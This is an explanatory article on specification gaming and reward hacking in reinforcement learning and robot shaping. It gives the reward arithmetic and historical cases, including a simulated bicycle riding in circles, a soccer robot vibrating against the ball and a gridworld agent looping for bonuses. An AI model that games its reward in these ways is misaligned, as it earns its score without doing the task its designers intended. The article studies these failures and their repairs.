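# Specification gaming and robot shaping: early cases of learning agents exploiting their reward functions

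## How does a reward define a task, and what does it mean to game it?

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", according to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind. Engineers have met the problem mostly in systems that learn by trial and error, such as robots, game-playing programs and simulated creatures. It can also arise in robot shaping, a method that engineers adopted from animal training in the 1990s. The trainer rewards rough attempts at first and better ones later, and each added reward is another that the learner might collect without doing the job.

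Most of the cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A reader needs only a few of the field's basic ideas to follow the cases.

### States, actions and rewards

A hypothetical household robot has to put three toys from a bedroom floor into a toy box. At each time step, the robot's control program, called the agent, receives a description of the situation, called the state, which covers which toys are on the floor, which are in the box and what the gripper holds. The agent then chooses an action, such as picking up a toy or dropping it into the box. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward, and the loop repeats. "Environment" here means everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's motors and camera and the code that calculates the reward.

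The reward function is the rule that produces the agent's numerical rewards. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

The sum in question is the return. Designers usually count later rewards for less: they multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With r₁ for the first reward, r₂ for the second and so on, the return is

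G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose the robot has three toys to put away and earns 10 when the last one lands in the box, and nothing before that. Each toy takes two steps, one to pick it up and one to drop it in, so the 10 arrives at the sixth step. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. If the robot wastes two steps first, the return falls to 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.8. Discounting therefore rewards speed. A penalty for each step can also do this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments on a grid of cells, in which the agent loses 1 at every step and gains 50 on reaching a goal. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task has no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

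Because chance can affect what happens, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. There may be several optimal policies (the robot can take the toys in any order), and in all but small problems a learning algorithm only approximates one.

The agent in this loop receives only states and numerical rewards, not the owner's wish for a tidy room. That wish affects the agent only as far as the designer managed to express it in the reward function, and whether a policy is optimal depends on that function alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that developers log the measures they care about separately from the training reward, because a rising reward is not by itself evidence that the task is getting done. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues,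 2016) explains that what the designer regards as a bug is, for the agent, part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward".

Leike and colleagues deliberately built this gap into their environments. Each environment has a reward function R, whose output the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which scores what the designers want and which the agent never observes. They trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps in each environment. Where R and R* differed, both algorithms became quite good at earning R but did badly on R*. The researchers acknowledge that this result was nearly inevitable, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with such a difference. They also grant the objection that it is unfair to score an agent by a rule it cannot see, but reply that real applications are likely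 to put agents in that position. Outside a test environment, the designer has no access to R* either, because it exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer wants.

### Why designers add rewards along the way

A reward of 10 for the finished job is close to what the owner wants, but the robot may never receive it. At the start the robot has no information about toys or boxes and tries actions more or less at random. If only one of its ten possible actions is useful at each step, it will make six useful choices in a row once in a million attempts on average. Until that happens every attempt scores zero, and the learning algorithm has no data to rank one action above another.

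Researchers call a reward of this kind sparse. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, that machine learning systems have trouble with even simple objectives if reaching them takes a long time or many decisions in sequence.

The usual response is to reward partial progress. The robot could earn 1 for every toy that drops into the box, on top of the 10 for finishing. Two useful choices in a row, which happen about once in a hundred attempts, now earn a reward. Once the robot has learned to deal with the first toy, it again needs only two lucky choices for the second. This kind of extra reward is called a shaping reward. Designers usually have a reason for adding one. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent often needs frequent, informative rewards to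 discover a sparse or delayed objective within a practical amount of training.

But the extra reward gives the invented robot a second way to earn. It can lift a toy back out of the box, which costs nothing, and drop it in again for another 1. Tidying up produces the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 11, and then the task is over. Moving one toy in and out produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, for a return of γ/(1 − γ²). Which of the two is better depends on the discount factor:

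| Policy | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Put all three toys away | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| Move one toy in and out for ever | 4.7 | 49.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the owner gets a tidy room. At 0.99, the value Leike and colleagues used for both of their learning algorithms, the best available policy leaves two toys on the floor permanently. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the misspecified task, not to any flaw in the algorithm, and the arithmetic here supports that view. A designer who was satisfied with this reward at 0.9 and later raised the discount factor for an unrelated reason could easily miss the problem, because the reward function would not have changed.

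Many of the early cases instead used evolutionary search, which does not need step-by-step rewards. A program generates many candidate designs, scores each one with a rule called the fitness function, then keeps the best scorers and randomly varies them to make the next generation. As with a reward, the designer writes the fitness function to stand in for what they want, so a candidate that scores well in an unwanted way survives just as a good solution would.

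### What the specification includes

In the definition, Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the reward function. Suppose, for example, that the toy box counts toys with a light beam across its opening, and the robot's empty gripper breaks the beam just as a toy does. The robot can then collect reward by waving its gripper over the box, even if the rule "1 for every toy in the box" is sensible.

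*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the scoring rule is at fault, and the agent earns its reward through behaviour that is valid under the rule but useless for its purpose. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or omits a constraint that everyone took for granted. The distinction matters mainly because the repairs differ. Designers would change the reward to stop an agent from moving a toy in and out, but would build a better box to stop it from waving at the light beam. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy, because the reward and environment define the task jointly, and the faulty beam could be placed in either category.

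Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is the full description of what the designer wants, including things nobody would think to mention, such as that the toys end up in the box, none of them are broken and the cat is unharmed. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, here the 1 and the 10. The revealed specification is what the system turns out to do in use. Gaming is behaviour that satisfies the design specification but not the ideal one. A robot that keeps dropping toys beside the box fails to satisfy either, so its behaviour would not count as gaming.

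The design specification nearly always contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the intended result. The number of toys dropped into the box is a proxy for a tidy room. Rudner and Toner observe that many of machine learning's largest advances have come on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find. In image classification, for instance, developers want a model that is right about any picture, but they train it to make as few mistakes as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures, and this works fairly well.

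The other half of the definition, the intended outcome, can differ between people running the same program. Krakovna and colleagues describe two purposes. A researcher who uses a video game to compare learning algorithms wants to know how well each one can pursue a given objective, so a high score through a loophole is a good sign. For someone who wants the task itself done, exploiting the loophole is a failure. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends on what someone intended, which can't be determined by inspecting the reward function.

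### Reward hacking and specification gaming

The problem has two common names. Amodei and colleagues popularised "reward hacking", which they listed as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. They use it for cases where an objective function has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A year later, Leike and colleagues used "reward gaming" to mean exploiting an unintended loophole in the reward specification.

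The term "specification gaming" caught on in April 2018, when Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the gridworlds, published a list of recorded cases under that name. She wanted a term that covered evolutionary algorithms gaming a fitness function as well as reinforcement learning agents hacking a reward. She restricted it to behaviour that is clearly a hack, leaving out solutions that are merely poor. Later writers mostly repeat the definition that opens DeepMind's 2020 article.

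Papers differ on how reward hacking relates to specification gaming. The term "reward hacking" suggests the narrower idea, since it mentions only the reward, but Amodei and colleagues already used it to cover results from evolutionary search and robots that get their reward by blocking their own cameras. *AI Finds A Way* treats the two terms as synonyms. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) calls them related concepts and connects reward hacking in particular with ambiguities and flaws in reward functions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates them by when the behaviour occurs. It uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns from faulty rewards during training and "specification gaming" for what the model does with a flawed task once in use, though it adds that the second may often result from the first.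 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Skalse and colleagues (2022) with a mathematical definition based on whether raising the written reward can lower the true one.

The choice of word matters little for the early cases, because the program usually exploits the same rule it is training on. The engineers who trained robots with graded rewards in the 1990s worked before either term was in common use.

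## What was robot shaping, and what did Dorigo and Colombetti find?

Robot shaping was a method of training robots by scoring their actions moment by moment instead of programming every movement by hand. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti developed it in the 1990s with collaborators at the Politecnico di Milano. They borrowed the word "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

### From pigeons to pole balancing

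In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), identifies this as the first time Skinner shaped an animal by hand, with a person watching the animal and choosing when to reward it. In his earlier experiments, such as those with lever-pressing rats, the apparatus had delivered the rewards automatically.

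The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in a short article where Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives food whenever the dog's head rises above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and rewards only the lifts that clear it. The dog then gets nothing for lifting its head to the old height, whereas the toy-tidying robot could keep earning its extra 1 for the same toy.

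A trainer who follows Skinner's procedure can still teach something unintended. In 1952 the magazine LOOK brought Skinner a young Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. He taped stripes to the wall, only to help him judge the height of each jump, and within twenty minutes the dog was running up it. Peterson suspects from the photographs that the dog had also come to use the stripes and was jumping at the highest one. Skinner would have rewarded the same jumps whether the dog was learning to run up the wall or to jump at the highest stripe, so the rewards could not have favoured either behaviour.

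Machine learning researchers were using a related idea by 1985. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto trained a simulated controller on easier problems before harder ones. The controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Fifty times a second it pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. The researchers counted how many times the controller failed before it managed 10,000 steps in a row, or about 3.3 minutes.

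| Final task | Failures when starting from scratch | Failures when starting with easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

With the heavy pole, training on the easier task first did not reduce the total number of failures. It helped only if a trained controller was already available, since that controller could adapt with 20 more failures. When the researchers shortened the track in stages, the total fell to less than a third. In all three cases, they changed the pole or the track but not the failure signal. The controller received no reward for partial success, so it could not collect such a reward repeatedly.

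In another experiment they did change the penalties, to make the controller keep the pole out of a narrow band within 1° of vertical, where a balanced pole naturally stays. They added a penalty for being in the band, a tenth the size of the penalty for failure, and the share of time spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced the share further, but it also made hitting the ends of the track relatively more attractive, and the controller failed more often. Selfridge and colleagues mention this in passing, as a trade-off rather than a loophole. It still has much in common with later cases, because the designers adjusted one penalty for one purpose and the learner's behaviour depended on how that penalty compared with the other.

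The same researchers thought that an all-or-nothing signal limited the controller because it didn't distinguish good performance from adequate performance. They wanted more continuous feedback, and imagined giving robots a series of goals: avoid failure, then keep the pole upright, then keep it still, and eventually do all this with as little work as possible. In 1992 Gullapalli and Barto applied shaping to a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) lists their experiment among the early uses of shaping rewards.

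### How Alecsys learned

Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, connected both simulated and real robots to a learning program called Alecsys. It was a learning classifier system, a type of program that the computer scientist John Holland had invented. A classifier, in this sense, is a rule with a condition and an action, and each rule has a number attached to it, its strength. The programming handbook *Clever Algorithms* sets out the processing loop, which runs roughly as follows for a hypothetical robot with one light sensor on each side:

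1. The sensors place a message on a list. The message 10 might mean that there is light on the left and none on the right.
2. The system compares the message with the condition of every rule. Suppose that two rules match: "if 10, turn left" and "if 10, turn right".
3. The matching rules compete. The stronger one usually wins, though not always, so weaker rules also get an occasional trial.
4. The system sends the winning action to the motors and deletes the old messages.

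The robot learned by changing the strengths of its rules. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book about their robots, describes the process. After each action the robot received a reward or a punishment, which raised or lowered the strength of the rule responsible. Part of the change then passed back to any rules that had activated that one, a procedure called the bucket brigade. If the trainer wants the robot to approach the light, "if 10, turn left" gains strength every time it wins, and "if 10, turn right" loses strength when it wins, until the robot nearly always turns left.

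Adjusting strengths can only rank the rules the system already has. A genetic algorithm creates new ones by copying strong rules with variations. The controller therefore contains its own small evolutionary search over rules.

Learning this way takes many trials, and a physical robot is slow. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, names three remedies: running the system on parallel hardware, dividing the task among several classifier systems, and having a trainer guide the learning so that it needs fewer cycles. The AutonoMouse, a small mobile robot, learned to approach a light source even when Dorigo added noise or disabled some of its parts. According to Shalizi, most of the group's robots had motorised wheels, bumpers, sonar and light sensors with a very broad field of view, and received commands from a desktop computer through a cable or modem. Their tasks included following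 a light, running home at a loud noise, gathering "food" and bringing it back, and finding a light behind an obstacle.

The robots learned fairly quickly and performed well, though better on simple behaviours than on complex ones. Dorigo and Colombetti concluded that results from simulation carried over smoothly to real robots. Shalizi qualifies this a little, saying that the simulated robots learned better than the real ones, as one would expect because real components never work quite as they should. Shalizi also says that the learning procedure adapted to those quirks.

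### One learner or several?

Dorigo and Colombetti's main finding concerned how to divide up the learning. They compared three architectures. In a monolithic architecture, a single classifier system learns the whole behaviour. In a flat architecture, several classifier systems work side by side, and each learns its own part of the behaviour. A hierarchical architecture adds coordinators, which learn when to use each basic response.

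Shalizi gives the example of a robot that should chase lights but run for shelter when there is a loud noise. One module can learn to chase and another to hide, while a coordinator learns that hiding takes priority. The chasing module needs no information about noise or shelter, and the hiding module needs none about lights. As an invented illustration, if the light and the shelter can each lie in one of 16 directions, and the noise is either on or off, a monolithic learner faces 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 situations. The chasing module faces 16, the hiding module 32, and the coordinator 2 (the hiding module is active or it isn't), for a total of 50.

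The trainer also chooses a training strategy. Holistic shaping trains the whole behaviour at once. Modular shaping trains each basic behaviour separately, then switches off learning in those modules and trains the coordinator. Dorigo and Colombetti found that the best results came when both the architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. For the robot that chases and hides, this means using separate modules and training them separately. Shalizi similarly reports from the book that modular shaping worked better with several specialised systems, and holistic shaping with a monolithic one.

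This is an empirical result about particular robots and tasks. Shalizi points out that the book has no quantitative explanation of why some training regimes work better than others. The number of situations is probably part of the reason, but a designer cannot use it to decide how finely to divide a behaviour, and it does not include the work of writing the extra scores.

That matters here because modular shaping needs a separate scoring rule for every module and for the coordinator. The rules for the basic behaviours are often easy to write. The coordinator's rule is harder because the trainer must make sure that a series of local decisions about what to reward produces the right behaviour overall. Suppose the noise comes and goes every few seconds. A robot that runs for shelter whenever it is loud and chases the light whenever it is quiet earns a reward at every step. Each reward is reasonable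 on its own, but the robot may shuttle back and forth all day without reaching the shelter or the light.

### What an immediate score rules out

A piece of software called the reinforcement program delivered the robot's rewards and punishments, one for each step. A bucket brigade can in principle carry credit back over many steps, but in the 1994 experiments, as Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, explain, Dorigo and Colombetti set the discount factor to zero. In the formula for the return, every term after the first then disappears:

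G = r₁ + 0·r₂ + 0·r₃ + … = r₁

The value of an action is the reward that immediately follows it, so an optimal policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of what happens afterwards.

This removes one important class of exploits. For example, a robot beside a lamp might receive a reward of 1 for a step towards the lamp, 0.1 for resting beside it and 0 for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, resting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while repeatedly stepping away and back is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. The loop is the better policy at any discount factor above about 0.11. At zero, resting is worth 0.1 and stepping away is worth nothing, so the robot stays by the lamp. A loop of this kind, like the one that appeared in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, requires accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later, which a policy that is optimal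 for a discount factor of zero never does.

The protection can fail when resting and stepping away get exactly the same score, because the robot then has no immediate reason to prefer either and may wander. It also fails when every step of the loop scores well, as with the robot that shuttles between light and shelter. And it doesn't help when the score itself is wrong. If the reinforcement program measures progress with a brightness sensor, and a shiny wall reads brighter than the lamp, even a robot without foresight will drive to the wall.

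Short-sightedness also has a drawback, because many tasks require a poor step now for the sake of a better one later. To reach a light behind an obstacle, a robot may first have to move away from the light. If the reinforcement program punishes every such step, a robot with a discount factor of zero will stay stuck behind the obstacle. The trainer has to anticipate the detour and reward it. In effect, the trainer supplies all the foresight, so the result can be no better than the trainer's idea of a good step. Modern proposals to train AI systems on a supervisor's immediate approval involve a similar trade-off.

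Dorigo and Colombetti had a practical reason to accept it. Shalizi notes that a reinforcement program that judged only whether the overall behaviour was correct would be nicer. But when a reward comes late, it is hard to work out which of many earlier rules deserves the credit, a problem known as credit assignment. Selfridge and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with the pole, where a failure usually followed a long series of decisions.

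Some tasks also need a robot with memory. Colombetti and Dorigo distinguish "pseudosequences", in which current sensor readings are enough to choose each action, from proper sequences, in which the right action depends on some internal state. A purely reactive robot can learn only pseudosequences. Colombetti and Dorigo found that communication between the trainer and the robot helped with proper sequences. They gave the robot a "reinforcement sensor" that showed whether the last signal was a reward or a punishment, and rules for recovering from errors emerged. Shalizi adds that the reinforcement program may itself have to take the robot's internal state into account. Whether a movement is right can then depend on that state, which makes the program harder to write and to check by watching the robot.

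### Was the robot taught the right thing?

*Incremental Robot Shaping*, which Dorigo and Colombetti co-wrote with Urzelai and Floreano, treats the reinforcement program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. Learning then translates it into a working controller, much as a compiler turns a program into machine code (the paper does not make this comparison).

The translation differs from a compiler's because, as Urzelai and colleagues describe it, it is sensitive to features of the robot and its surroundings that nobody has modelled and that the designer may not know about. This sensitivity allowed the AutonoMouse to cope with damaged parts. But the shiny wall is also a feature that nobody modelled. The same process, which strengthens whatever has earned reward in the actual environment, leads a robot both to adapt to a broken sensor and to exploit a misleading one. It would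 be hard to keep the adaptation and remove the exploitation without improving the reward itself.

The researchers concluded that testing matters more for a trained robot than for conventional software, and they built this into a procedure called Behavior Analysis and Training (BAT). The designer first describes the robot, its environment and the target behaviour, then breaks that behaviour down into simpler ones. The designer then adds any extra sensors or motors, programs or trains the control modules, and finally assesses the behaviour. Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi (1996) applied the procedure to two mobile robots and a manipulator arm. Dorigo and Colombetti (1998), in a book also called *Robot shaping*, present it as an example of a new engineering discipline, "behavior engineering".

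Urzelai and colleagues see two possible reasons for a robot failing its assessment. Either the learning process is at fault and the robot has not learned what it was taught, or the reinforcement program is at fault and the robot has learned correctly but "has not been taught the right thing". The assessment has to distinguish between the two.

The first could happen with their own learning algorithm. It represented a motor command as a string of 0s and 1s, and when the reinforcement program punished a command, the algorithm made the command with every digit flipped more likely. Suppose that 11 drives both wheels forward, 00 drives both backward and 10 turns the robot. If the robot drives forward when it should turn, the program is right to punish it, but the punishment makes the robot more likely to reverse, which is also wrong. More training may correct this, since the program will punish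 reversing too.

More training does not help a robot that has been taught the wrong thing, and may make matters worse. Designers can check for this by comparing the robot's score under the reinforcement program with a separate judgement of whether it did the task. When the robot fails the task, a low score suggests a problem with learning, and a high score suggests a problem with the reinforcement program. A low score on a task done well is less alarming, and would mean that the program punishes a solution the designer had not thought of.

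The modular system that Urzelai and colleagues built shows why the separate judgement is essential. Each module could switch on its own learning when its performance dropped below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals. But the same reinforcement program both trained the module and measured its performance, so a module that earned 95% positive signals for the wrong behaviour would never trigger retraining. Only the final assessment, which BAT requires the designer to carry out independently, could catch the error.

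Most specification gaming belongs under "not taught the right thing", but that category also includes cases where the robot exploits no loophole. For example, a designer might accidentally reward the robot for approaching the wrong lamp, and the robot would learn to drive there. The distinction helps locate the fault. Urzelai and colleagues warn that establishing whether a robot has been taught the right thing might be "far from trivial" in practical applications.

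### Innate behaviours and progress rewards

Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, followed animal training more closely. Their robot began with innate behaviours, each consisting of a sequence of actions and the conditions that enabled them. A trainer modified these into new behaviours by giving well-timed rewards, and the robot learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behaviour. The starting repertoire matters with animals too. Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky that the magazine brought him a Dalmatian, since Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up. A robot that can only modify existing behaviours presumably has fewer ways to earn reward improperly than one that builds its rules from scratch, but also fewer ways to solve the task.

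Maja Matarić worked on groups of robots and published her method in 1994. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Matarić, 1996) summarises an experiment in which four wheeled robots with grippers learned to collect pucks and bring them home. She had programmed the basic behaviours in advance: avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting. The robots had to learn when to use each one, based on whether they had a puck, were at home, were near another robot, and whether it was night. These four yes-or-no conditions made only 16 situations, but the robots could not explore them quickly or evenly because they got in each other's way and their sensors were noisy.

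Her solution was to reward several goals separately and to add "progress estimators", functions that give a positive or negative signal according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. She argues that these make learning less sensitive to occasional errors and encourage exploration. They also make a robot less likely to earn a reward for inappropriate behaviour that achieves the goal by chance. This last benefit runs against the usual worry about shaping, because a reward given only for the final result can also reinforce the wrong behaviour if the robot reaches that result by accident.

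Mataric compared three sets of rewards over twenty trials each: separate goals with progress estimators, separate goals without them, and a standard algorithm called Q-learning with a reward only for dropping a puck at home. She scored each by how much of the correct policy the robots had learned, not by how much reward they had collected. This kind of measure can show that a robot has been taught the wrong thing, but the designer must already know the correct policy, which was feasible with 16 situations and five behaviours.

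Mataric also writes that reinforcement learning methods hide the designer's knowledge in the reward function, often in an ad hoc way, rather than encoding it explicitly. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) later tried to avoid writing such rewards by hand by having agents learn to predict them from a series of easier tasks. Mataric's progress estimators still depended on the designer's judgement of what counted as progress, but they could be negative, so a robot that carried a puck towards home and then turned around could lose reward on the way back.

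## How did shaping rewards go wrong in early experiments?

A robot in Matarić's experiment could lose reward by turning round while carrying a puck home. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards its goal without penalising it for moving away, and it rode in circles. The bicycle is the best documented of the early cases. There is less evidence for three others, involving a soccer robot, a Lego robot and a vacuum cleaner.

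### The bicycle that rode in circles

The agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv and Alstrøm used one neural network for balancing and another for steering.

Balancing a bicycle and steering it toward a goal interfere with each other. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook describes trying to ride a different simulated bicycle using a keyboard. To turn right, Cook had to push the handlebars to the left, because that tips the bicycle to the right and the lean produces the turn. An agent that points the front wheel at the goal will start to fall away from the goal.

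Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a later bicycle experiment that covered only balancing. At each time step, the agent received the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the bicycle's angle from the vertical with its angular velocity and acceleration. It chose one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a sideways shift of the rider's weight. The reward was −1 for a fall and 0 at every other step. To solve the task, the agent had to stay up for 1,000 seconds, covering 2.8 kilometres at about 10 kilometres an hour.

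The learning algorithm in both experiments was Sarsa(λ). It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and chooses its next action a′. The algorithm then calculates the error in its old estimate,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the new value, by αδ, where α is the learning rate. The λ controls how much of the same correction goes to earlier choices. Each step further back, the share shrinks by a factor of γλ. Randløv used α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so if every estimate starts at zero, a fall lowers the estimate for the last action by 0.5 and for the action ten steps earlier by about 0.27. Dorigo and Colombetti's robots, with their discount factor of zero, learned only from the immediate score. The bicycle agent could learn that an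 action was good because of what came later, which it needed for balancing and which also made it possible to learn a loop.

For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

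In a made-up example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal, and it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, far from the goal. It earns 40 on the half of each lap that brings it 40 metres closer, then moves 40 metres away again on the other half.

| Part of the lap | Change in distance to the goal | Reward, no penalty for driving away | Reward, equal penalty for driving away |
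|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 40 metres closer | +40 | +40 |
| Away from the goal | 40 metres further | 0 | −40 |
| Whole lap | none | +40 | 0 |

A straight ride to the goal earns 1,000 and then ends. The circling bicycle passes 1,000 after 25 laps, or about 19 minutes at the speed in Randløv's later experiment, and keeps earning. Without discounting, a larger reward for reaching the goal would delay the point at which circling earns more, but could not prevent it.

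This arithmetic explains why circling earned reward, but not quite why the bicycle circled where it did. A lap of 126 metres earns 40, less than a third of what the same distance earns in a straight line. With any discounting, the agent would do better to ride most of the way to the goal and circle there. Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), do place the circles around the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a second reason for the circling, which is that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. An agent that had barely learned to stay upright could ride a circle more easily than a straight line, and the reward function did nothing to discourage circling. So the behaviour was probably not the optimal policy even under the faulty reward, and the agent seems instead to have settled on a path that was easy to ride and happened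 to earn reward.

Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024) describes a variant in which the extra reward is for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, an agent can collect more reward by circling safely than by attempting the turn.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues put an agent in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. They gave it a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and no penalty for moving left or up. Over 100 attempts, averaged across 50 runs, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it learned that it could collect the bonus by going back and forth. At their discount factor of 0.99, moving right and left forever is worth about 50, while the bonuses on the direct route add up to about 33, plus whatever the goal is worth.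 The grid has no physics that could make circling stable, so the reward function alone was enough to produce the failure.

A rewarded loop does most harm when the task is supposed to end. The same researchers found that an unguarded bonus did less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a cart. They explain that a loop can be good there because the aim is to keep going for as long as possible.

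### Repairing the bicycle's reward

Randløv and Alstrøm's diagnosis suggests an obvious fix, which is to penalize driving away from the goal. In the table above, a penalty equal to the reward for approaching reduces the net reward for a lap to zero. A penalty of half a point per metre would still leave 20 points on every lap. A penalty of two points per metre would make the agent lose reward by circling, but a beginner that wobbles back and forth would lose reward too, and might do better by falling off early and ending the ride. A theorem published a year later explains why an exact match is safe.

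Randløv and Alstrøm did get their agent to the goal, and remarked that the reward functions had to be designed "with great care". Cook puts the training at 1,700 practice rides in one place, but elsewhere at thousands of rides to learn not to fall and thousands more to learn to ride towards a goal. These counts disagree, so they are best taken as an order of magnitude. Even after this training, Cook writes, the bicycle could not travel in a straight line and its behaviour was "rather drunken".

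Cook had no better luck with rewards. The controller in these trials had access to the simulator. At each instant it tried out three options (push the handlebars left, push them right or leave them alone), simulated what would happen if it then did nothing more until the bicycle crashed, and took the option with the best outcome. "Best" was for Cook to define, and three definitions failed in turn:

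- When Cook rewarded staying upright, the bicycle almost stopped and kept its balance by stunts such as spinning the handlebars in full circles. On the simulated bicycle the handlebars could turn all the way round without hitting the frame, and there were no cables to twist.
- When Cook rewarded speed, the bicycle swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it faster.
- When Cook rewarded riding in a straight line, the bicycle rode very straight and promptly fell over, since staying up would have meant leaving the line.

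The first two are clear cases of gaming. The third is closer to a plain conflict between the reward and the task. In each case, the controller compared simulated outcomes using a wrong rule. It did not learn from experience, so a long training run cannot explain the results. Cook considered weighted combinations of the three, but thought the question would then become how long people take to learn to program the controller, rather than how long the controller takes to learn to ride.

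Cook eventually stopped using rewards. People who had practised on the simulator said they concentrated on the angle of lean, and Cook used their reports to build a controller with two artificial neurons, which worked almost immediately. The first neuron calculates how far the bicycle should lean to reach the desired heading, and the second calculates how hard to push the handlebars to get that lean.

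### The soccer robot that vibrated against the ball

The soccer robot story is usually traced to Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which also contains the policy invariance theorem. In Parr's outline of the story, the designers wanted a robot to score goals. Because an untrained robot rarely scores, they also rewarded it for reaching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score.

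Touching the ball repeatedly scored well because each touch is quick. Even if a goal is worth 100 times as much as a touch, a robot that touches the ball five times a second earns the value of a goal every 20 seconds, without having to beat an opponent or risk missing. The designer weighed one touch against one goal, but the robot's total reward also depends on how often it can do each in a game.

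This case is weak evidence for the mechanism because it is an anecdote, and Parr's version doesn't give the learning algorithm or the size of either reward. The mechanism is still plausible, since the same one trapped the agent on the grid.

A soccer team from the same period shows how designers could guard against the problem. Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe a team of simulated players that they evolved for the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They too thought that a program would almost never learn from goals alone, and they too gave credit for approaching and kicking the ball. But they ranked the parts of the score so that each one outweighed all the lesser parts combined:

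| Part of the score | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | a thousandth of a point |
| Kicking the ball | a hundredth of a point |
| Keeping the ball in the opponents' half | a tenth of a point |
| Turning and running at least once | 1 point |
| Scoring goals | 1 point each, up to 10 |
| Winning instead of losing | 30 points |

A player could kick the ball a thousand times and still gain no more than a hundredth of a point. To get full credit, it also had to see the ball roll out of kicking range, so tapping the ball in place was not enough. Andre and Teller stress that once a team had learned to score, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect on its fitness.

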